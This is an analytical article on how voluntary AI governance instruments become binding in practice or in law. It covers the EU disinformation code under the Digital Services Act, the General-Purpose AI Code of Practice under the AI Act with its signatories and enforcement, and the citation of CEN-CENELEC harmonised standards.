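# When Voluntary AI Codes, Standards and Guidance Become Binding

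## What separates a voluntary code from a binding rule?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence partly through statutes and partly through soft law, meaning written norms that aim to guide conduct but are not themselves legally binding. Soft law includes codes of practice, technical standards, official guidance, and companies' public safety pledges. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that a court or public authority can enforce directly. In AI the two are closely linked, and companies often treat soft-law texts as something they have to follow.

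Definitions of soft law vary. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gary Marchant (2019) counted as soft law any instrument that sets substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. This includes private standards, certification schemes and even oversight arrangements inside a company's board. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, sorted 41 sets of AI guidelines and found that how many qualify as soft law depends on one's view of international law. For a company deciding whether it can ignore a text, the consequences of ignoring it matter more than whether it counts as soft law.

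In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies created 36 per cent, so soft law is often a tool of the state and not just industry self-regulation. Only about 30 per cent publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count predates the instruments that now matter most, including the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code).

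### Why governments use soft law for AI

The usual argument for voluntary codes starts with the fact that legislatures and agencies move more slowly than technology, which Marchant calls the pacing problem. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no hard law specific to the field. A body that writes a voluntary code can revise it without an agency's rulemaking procedure, and several bodies can try rival approaches at once.

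Governments also use voluntary codes to draw on outside expertise. AI cuts across industries that separate agencies oversee, and some worries about it, such as mass unemployment or the dangers of far more capable future systems, fall within no agency's mandate. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and a code lets them draft rules alongside officials and outside groups. Pasqua argues in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that this joint drafting wins broader support for the rules and lets governments try out ideas such as risk assessments before writing them into law.

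Lawmakers sometimes turn to a code because they lack the votes or the time to pass a statute. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, found this in the making of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. When negotiators lacked the time or political will to settle a standard, they promised a future code, which let them appear to act while postponing the argument. A code can also reach countries that a statute cannot. More than 40 countries have endorsed the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

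Marchant favours soft law but calls it second best, because the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, the wording is often too vague to measure compliance, and a company can use a code as whitewash. Marchant's 2019 forecast that no comprehensive regulation of AI would come for some time has only partly held up, since the EU adopted its AI Act five years later. But that Act leaves much of its detail to codes and standards, so in Europe soft law now fills in statutes more than it substitutes for them.

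### What "binding" can mean

A text is formally binding if breaching it is itself a breach of law that a court or authority can sanction. The EU AI Act is binding in this sense.

A text that falls short of that may still have legal effect because a decision-maker must or may take it into account. For instance, it can be evidence of what a careful company does, or a reason to reduce a fine. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators of online platforms, issues recommendations that work this way. According to the DSA text published by the Council of the EU (2022), these recommendations do not bind national regulators, but a regulator that departs from them should explain why, and the European Commission may consider the departure when it judges whether the member state has complied with the Act.

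Finally, a text that is not formally binding can be binding in practice if the consequences of departing from it are so serious that the people it addresses treat it as mandatory. Those consequences need not be legal. Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals accept papers only from scientists who show that they follow agreed research standards.

Reading statutes and judgments establishes whether a text has legal effect, but showing that it binds in practice requires evidence of who left, who stayed and what consequences leaving had.

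Political scientists who study treaties use a finer scale, grading norms on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a text commits those it addresses. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, whereas the OECD principles carry no legal penalty. Precision is how closely the text defines the conduct it calls for. One principle from a 2017 conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, is that designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals align with human values, which leaves nearly everything to the designer. Delegation is the authority third parties have to interpret the text, apply it and settle disputes. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, publishes guidance on releasing powerful models but has no power to supervise anyone who adopts it. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary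 independently, so a code may be very precise and closely audited but impose no formal obligation.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A soft-law text usually gets its force from another body of law or from an official, and rarely from its own wording. How it gets that force determines who can enforce it and what a company risks.

| Route | Who can enforce | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A statute attaches a benefit to following the text | The authority that supervises the statute | Loss of the benefit; a fine only for breaching the statute itself |
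| A statute or contract copies the text in | Authorities and courts; for a contract, the other party | Fines under the statute; damages or loss of the contract |
| An authority announces how it will use its powers | A company, against the authority | None for the company; the authority may lose its decision in court |
| A court takes the text as its measure of care | Whoever suffered the harm | Damages |
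| A company's public promise counts as a representation | Consumer-protection authorities, customers, investors | Orders, penalties or damages for deception |
| Officials press for compliance with other powers in reserve | Nobody formally; officials choose whether to act | Closer scrutiny, or action on some other legal ground |

The benefit in the first row is often that compliance is easier to prove. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that the Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the law. A company may comply by other means, but then it has to show that it meets the law.

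The simplest way to make a voluntary code binding is to copy its content into a binding rule, after which nobody needs the original text. Pasqua traces the AI Act's rules on transparency and accountability to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Private parties do the same by contract. Marchant notes that some insurers made risk-management programmes a condition of cover for nanotechnology firms, and suggests that insurers, research funders and business partners could require adherence to AI codes in the same way. National regulators under the DSA may also accept commitments that a platform offers during an investigation and make them binding.

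Unlike the other routes, announcements by an authority constrain the authority itself. If a regulator publishes how it will interpret a vague term, a company that relied on that interpretation can argue in court that the regulator must follow it or justify the change. Companies can also learn from the publication what the regulator will accept, and most will see little reason to try anything else.

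Soft law can serve as a measure of care only when someone has been harmed and brings a claim. Marchant argues that courts can hold a company liable for damage that results from ignoring principles well established in its industry, but cites no AI case in which a court has done so. A company that advertises that it follows a code and then ignores it may be liable for deceiving its customers, but this liability doesn't cover companies that never promised to follow one.

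Pressure from officials is the hardest route to contest. Marchant observes that companies have reason to follow government guidelines on self-driving vehicles because they want to avoid formal regulation, which could cost them more. Officials may never need to state the threat, and until they act on it, a company usually has no decision to challenge in court.

### The EU disinformation code, from pledge to benchmark

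The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation passed through several of these stages in seven years. It began in 2018 as self-regulation, with standards that companies agreed among themselves and no outside body could enforce. The European Commission found shortcomings in the code's first period and in May 2021 published detailed guidance on how to fix them. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a strengthened code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, including some against malicious deepfakes. Each signatory still chose which commitments to accept. The Commission did not endorse the text, but it considered that the code as a whole met its expectations, and it became chair of the task force that keeps the code up to date.

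Precision had thus risen sharply, but obligation had not. *But did they really?*, an analysis of the platforms' reports from early 2023, found that the platforms had complied only partly and that their figures were in several cases missing, incomplete or unreliable.

The Digital Services Act ties voluntary codes of conduct to a legally binding duty. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. This duty is broadly worded, and codes of conduct make it more specific. A platform can count its adherence to a code as a measure that reduces risk, and independent auditors check every year whether it has kept its commitments. A platform that has broken the Act can offer to join a code as part of the remedy.

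Joining a code is voluntary. Under Article 45, the Commission may invite platforms to help draw up a code, and if signatories systematically fail to comply with it, the Commission may invite them to take the necessary action. Under recital 104, in the Act's preamble, a platform's refusal of the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations" could count, where relevant, in deciding whether the platform has infringed the Act. This does not apply to a platform that properly explains its refusal. Recitals also guide interpretation without creating duties of their own, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of a duty in the Act's articles. Under the same recital, taking part in a code does not by itself establish compliance, so the code is not a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who follow a named instrument from liability.

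Griffin nevertheless concludes that participation is "all but inescapable" for the largest platforms. The duty to reduce risk is so vague that the Commission has wide discretion to treat absence from a code as a sign of failure. For example, when Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023, Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, responded, "I know the code is voluntary but make no mistake", and promised vigorous and urgent scrutiny of the company's compliance with EU law. Jourová applied this pressure before the code had any official status under the Act, but the Commission had other powers in reserve.

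The code gained that status after its signatories asked in October 2024 for it to be assessed under the Act, according to IRIS Merlin's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and the Board endorsed it on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) calls the integrated code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. A senior EU official told Kroet (2025), in *Online platforms disinformation code going formal, but X is out*, that the Commission "cannot force them to stay in".

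The platforms used that freedom before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the measures each service accepted in 2022 with those it accepted in January 2025. The average fell by 31 per cent, from about 77 to about 53 out of 132 (the organisation counts four commitments as measures). Support for fact-checkers fell by 64 per cent. LinkedIn went from 99 measures to 47. It dropped fact-checking as disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment rated election misinformation a high risk, and it gave up several measures for users partly because of "auditing challenges". This last reason suggests that some companies withdrew because their promises were about to be checked. The timing does not prove it, since Meta had announced the end of its American fact-checking programme that same month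 and the political climate in Washington was changing. Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, overstates the matter when it calls the converted code "legally binding". The code has legal effect, but in practice Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all thought it safe to cut their commitments, even though they thought the code worth staying in.

X has stayed out of the code, and its case shows how leaving a voluntary code differs from breaching the Digital Services Act. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the decision rested on breaches of the Act's transparency duties, including a deceptive "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising archive. Leaving the code was not among the grounds. According to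 the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out its plan and must then submit an independent audit and implement any recommendations in full. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, but its opinion did not bind the Commission, which accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must consider.

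## What does the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI do to those who sign and those who do not?

The AI Act provided for codes of practice before the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was written, whereas the disinformation code gained its official status seven years after it began. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act places duties on the companies that provide these models and lets them rely on a code of practice to show that they meet those duties. Signing is optional, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

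### The duties and the detail the Code adds

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment changed the rules on codes but not the duties on model providers. The article numbers below follow the marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

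Every provider has four duties under Article 53(1). It must keep technical documentation on its model, including how it trained and tested it, and provide this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. It must give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

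Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55(1), the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article's four short points do not specify which tests to run, who in the company should be responsible, or when the provider should write up its results.

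The Code supplies that detail in twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides them into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider can record what the Act requires it to document. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Those who sign undertake to write a Model Report before releasing a model, setting out how they have assessed and reduced systemic risk, and to keep it current, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). They must also protect the model against theft and unauthorised release throughout its life. Digital Policy Alert notes that they must be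 able to reproduce their evaluations and use the results in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### What a signature proves

For both groups of duties, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available (Articles 53(4) and 55(2)). A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

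A harmonised standard, once it exists, gives more protection than a code because it brings a presumption of conformity. According to recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant this presumption. A signatory can therefore offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission may still find that evidence insufficient.

That evidence is useful only if the Code covers the duties in the Act. The Commission must assess this under Article 56(6). On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, it published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately found the Code adequate. A signatory therefore does not have to argue that the Code's measures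 are good enough, but it still has to show that it carries them out. The opinion is also open to revision, since Article 56(6) obliges the Commission and the Board to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their aims.

The Code is thus stronger than the disinformation code in one respect. The AI Act puts the duty to demonstrate another means of compliance in its articles, whereas the Digital Services Act mentions explaining a refusal only in its preamble. The AI Act penalises failing to comply, but not declining to sign.

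### What the 2026 amendment removed

Until the amendment, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". An implementing act is binding, and the Commission could adopt this one only after a committee of member-state representatives had voted. The Act did not define general validity. The term could be read broadly, as letting the Commission extend a code to companies that had never signed it, or narrowly, as only making the code an accepted way of showing compliance in every member state. The Commission had not used this power for the Code, because its August 2025 finding was only an opinion.

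The amendment deleted the power, so the Commission cannot now turn the Code as it stands into a rule for the whole Union by approving it. The legislators explained in recital 41 that the Commission should impose harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary, and that codes with so little legal effect did not need formal approval.

The amended Act still refers to "approved" codes but no longer provides any procedure for approving one. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers who do not adhere to an approved code must demonstrate compliance by other means, and Article 89(1) empowers the AI Office to monitor adherence to approved codes. If a court took the word literally, no code would qualify, and signatories would have to prove compliance by other means like everyone else. A court would probably read "approved" as "assessed as adequate", because the literal reading would defeat the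 purpose of letting providers rely on codes. Recital 41 supports this reading, since under it providers should be able to rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), on providers' representatives in the EU, where it evidently means Article 55(2).) Lawyers used the word loosely even before the amendment. Baker McKenzie (2025), for instance, called the opinion of August 2025 the Code's "formal approval". But a provider in a dispute with the Commission could reasonably argue for the literal reading.

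The amendment removed the Commission's power to extend an adequate code to all providers, but it did not change Article 56(9), which lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission would do so by implementing act, again after a vote by member states, and no provider could opt out. Article 56(9) mentions a deadline of 2 August 2025, but that date seems to apply only to a failure to finish a code in time, not to a later finding that a code is inadequate. Companies that prefer a voluntary code therefore have a reason not to weaken it too far.

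### Who signed, who refused and who signed in part

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and Fastweb. The list changes over time. For instance, Accexible was on it in April 2026 but not in September.

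Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, nor were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission, xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53. xAI instead signed the chapter with the most demanding commitments and left out the two that apply to every provider.

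The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is ambiguous about what a signature does. Signatories "signal their intent to adhere", yet the person who signs the form should have enough authority to "bind the provider" to the Code. Whatever effect signing has between the company and the AI Office, Article 101 of the Act, which lists the grounds for fining a model provider, does not mention breaking a code.

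Signatories also gain access to the officials who will judge their compliance. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently and to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among those that joined, and that the group first met at the end of January 2026. Companies that have not signed can write to the AI Office, but they have no seat on the taskforce, where officials and competitors work out what the commitments mean.

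### How the Commission supervises each group

The Commission promised signatories in July 2025 that it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, which it said would give them more predictability and less paperwork. Under its guidelines for model providers, published the same month, a provider that has not signed the Code should tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider complies.

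The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission cannot use them to add duties to the Act. They still affect how a provider spends its time. The Act lets a non-signatory choose its own method of compliance, but the Commission suggests that it explain that method by reference to the Code.

For the first year, the Commission could do little about a provider that followed neither approach. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two days before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to Daws' *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI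 Code* (2026). So signatories also explain how they comply, but they can do so under the Code's headings.

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 give the Commission a series of steps:

- It may request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91).
- If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, and may request access to it, including source code (Article 92). It may also do this to investigate systemic risks.
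- It may request that a provider take measures to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- It may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The 3 per cent limit is higher than the €15 million limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld or falsified information, ignored a measure under Article 93 or refused access for an evaluation.

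Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer, during talks with the AI Office, to take measures that reduce a risk. The Commission may then make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. This is the only place in these rules where a company's voluntary promise becomes formally binding on that company, and it applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. If Meta, which never signed the Code, offered a measure copied from it in such talks, that measure could become binding on Meta. Article 101 does not list breach of such a decision as a ground for a fine. The nearest ground is failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.

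When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, Article 101(1) also requires it to take into account commitments made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Act doesn't specify whether they should lower the fine, or by how much. The natural reading is that a company that kept its commitments deserves a lower fine. Signing might count against a company that then knowingly abandoned a commitment, because its signature shows that it knew what the Commission considered adequate.

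### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure, above all about how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These subjects correspond to the duties in Article 55. The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories.

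Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. She did not say that these providers were the signatories, although the Signatory Taskforce is one place where such dialogue takes place.

The requests on copyright went to many more companies. More than 30 developers received one because they had not published the summary of their training data that the Act requires, or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. This seems to be the clearest sign so far of how the AI Office chooses whom to question. Either reason could apply to a company whether or not it had signed the Code. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and then fine it for failing to respond.

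In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act, however, requires a non-signatory to show another way of meeting Articles 53 and 55, not the Code's chapters. If he is right about the AI Office's thinking, companies that rejected the Code are now being measured against it. But this is one lawyer's summary, and his firm sells compliance services to these providers, so it should not be taken as the AI Office's own position.

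### Reading the Code like a statute

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory divides responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Under Measure 8.2, it gives the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns a healthy risk culture.

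None of this is in Article 55, where the corresponding duty is only to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The report interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality, which limits a demand to what its aim justifies, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a rule its full practical effect. The report then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist.

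The report relies on *effet utile*, a principle that usually serves to make EU law effective, and here it can make a voluntary commitment stricter than its wording alone would suggest. The report is not a Commission decision, and interpreting a text carefully does not make it binding, since lawyers interpret contracts and private standards in similar ways. But a commitment in the Code, a report on that commitment and a checklist in the report now come between the clause in the Act and the person who has to carry out the duty. An official who has to judge whether a company's risk management is adequate will probably find the checklist convenient, as will the company's lawyers.

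### Two providers with the same practices

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and each released a model with systemic risk in 2026. Their documentation, testing, security and copyright policies are identical and fully match the Code, but only A has signed it.

A can give the AI Office its safety framework and Model Report and point to the measures in the Code that they implement. B has to describe the same practices and also argue that they satisfy Articles 53 and 55. That argument would be easy to make, since a gap analysis would show that B's practices match the Code. B would mostly need extra time from its lawyers and engineers, which a company of that size can spare. It would need much more if it had chosen different methods, because the Commission's opinion on the Code would then be of little help and B would have to defend each method on its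 merits.

The AI Office will mostly ask A whether it has done what it promised. B should expect more questions, about whether its approach is adequate. If B's answers are poor, the AI Office can move on to evaluating its model. The AI Office could also evaluate A's model, but it would probably take longer to reach that point, because it already knows what A's documents should contain.

A and B face the same maximum fine, €300 million, on the same grounds. If the Commission found that both had committed the same infringement, it would have to take A's commitments into account when setting the fine. B would have no commitments to offer unless it had made some under Article 93(3). The Act gives no formula for this, so nobody can calculate the size of A's advantage.

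If both companies abolish the separate team that provides assurance on risk, A departs from Measure 8.1. This isn't an infringement of the Act, but A can no longer rely on the Code on this point and has to show, as B does, that its remaining arrangements are adequate. A's departure is also easier to notice, because the AI Office can compare its practices with a published list of commitments, while B has to justify only the arrangements it has. A company that expects to follow the Code closely therefore gains from signing, but one that expects to change its methods often may be better off not signing.

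### Is the Code "effectively binding"?

Those who call the Code effectively binding have a good argument. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties. It also facilitated the Code's drafting, judged it adequate, chairs the taskforce that discusses its meaning, and assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose. A provider that wants to know in advance whether its practices are good enough has few other sources of guidance, so its safest course is to follow the Code.

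Whether companies must sign the Code is separate from whether they must do what it describes. Signing is not binding in practice: Meta has not signed, xAI did not sign all three chapters, and the number of full signatories fell in the first year. Companies that don't sign have to explain more and will probably face more questions, which large companies can manage. Smaller companies have less capacity to argue with a regulator, but they also have far less to explain if their models carry no systemic risk.

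The content of the Code is harder to avoid, at least for models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the same short clauses in Article 55, and the Commission has accepted one detailed account of how to satisfy them. The company's remaining freedom depends on whether the AI Office will accept a different method that works as well as the Code. If the Office instead measures every alternative against the Code line by line, companies that refuse to sign will have to follow the Code anyway, without the benefits of signing. The best evidence would be a decision about a non-signatory whose practices clearly differ from the Code. The copyright requests do not provide that evidence, because they concerned missing summaries and unanswered questions.

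### The code on marking and labelling AI content

A separate code, open for signature since 2026, helps companies comply with Article 50(2) and (4) of the Act, which require them to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect and to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve this code, but lets it adopt common rules if it finds the code inadequate. This code has less legal effect than the general-purpose AI Code, because Article 50 has no clause letting signatories rely on a code and does not require others to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations, including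 OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories. That number is not comparable with the other Code's 21 signatories, since the European Commission also invited companies that only supply marking or detection tools. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted this code, so its refusal to sign the general-purpose AI Code in 2025 was not a refusal of codes in general. Breaches of Article 50 can also cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, but national authorities handle much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance.

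## How do technical standards written outside government gain legal force?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. They write the harmonised standards that, unlike codes of practice, bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Most of their standards have no special legal status, and companies can choose whether to follow them. An AI standard gains legal force only after the Commission has requested it, reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

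### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have often stated only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, according to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems on subjects such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

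The process starts when the European Commission formally requests standards. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten subjects. Eight follow Articles 9 to 15, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system before it goes on sale. CEN and CENELEC may decline a request, but they had already accepted an earlier version of this one and given the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

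Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the drafters use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The standard's Z annex lists which provisions of the law each part covers. A company can claim the presumption of conformity only for those provisions, so a vague annex weakens its position in a dispute.

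Commission officials attend the meetings but cannot vote. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts.

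When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and accurately reflects the Act. The Commission used to rely on outside consultants for these checks, but it is using its own staff for the AI standards. It may refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies. If it is satisfied, it publishes a decision citing the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

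Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that this process was neither transparent nor accountable. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. By then the Commission had taken only one AI standard through the whole process, so the Ombudsman had much more evidence about the procedure than about its results.

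Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for standards, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable time. Following a common specification brings the same presumption as following a standard, but departing from one is harder because Article 41(5) requires the provider to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

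The Commission had good grounds to consider common specifications after CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines, but by July 2026 it had none in place for high-risk systems. A recital in the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) advises the Commission to consider first whether a delay is due to technical complexity. The Commission had described the subjects in its own request as "technically complex and novel", which made common specifications harder to justify.

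### What the presumption shifts and what it leaves open

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Without a standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must decide how to measure accuracy and on what data, and then persuade an authority that its choices were sound and the results good enough. If the Commission had cited a standard on accuracy, the company could show that it had followed the standard's method.

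Bisconti and Galisai describe the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The company would not have to defend a method of its own "line by line", because the Commission would have judged the standard's method adequate when it cited the standard. If an authority thought the software was inaccurate, it would have to show that the software fell short of Article 15 even though the company had followed the standard.

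The standard may still leave the company to decide the hardest part, which is how much error is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can specify how to test and document a system but cannot set a threshold that makes sense in every sector. An error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose setting thresholds in separate standards for each sector. If the accuracy standard follows this approach and nobody writes a hiring standard, the company would be presumed to have tested its software properly, but would still have to judge how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject.

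Testing is also hard to standardise because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest checking whether the measured properties stay stable under controlled changes, rather than whether the outputs are identical.

The presumption does not extend to other laws, so the company could follow every AI standard and still break the law on discrimination or data protection. Under Article 82, a national authority can also demand corrective action for a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

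For some products, standards also determine whether an outside body has to assess the system. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, a manufacturer whose product is also a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment. Under the same paragraph, manufacturers do not have to use an outside assessor solely because their product contains high-risk AI as a safety component. These two rules are much harder to reconcile if the AI standards do not exist.

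A manufacturer in this position may reasonably treat the standards as compulsory, because the Act lets it meet the requirements by other means only if it gives up the cheaper procedure. The job-ranking company has less reason to do so, because the Act lets providers of hiring software assess themselves whether or not they follow a standard.

### One standard cited, the rest late

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In the three months between those dates, companies could buy and follow the standard, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity.

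EN 18286 covers how a company organises and documents its work on AI systems, which Article 17 requires of providers. It sets no threshold for how accurate or robust a system has to be, so it is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it announces that the standard "changes everything".

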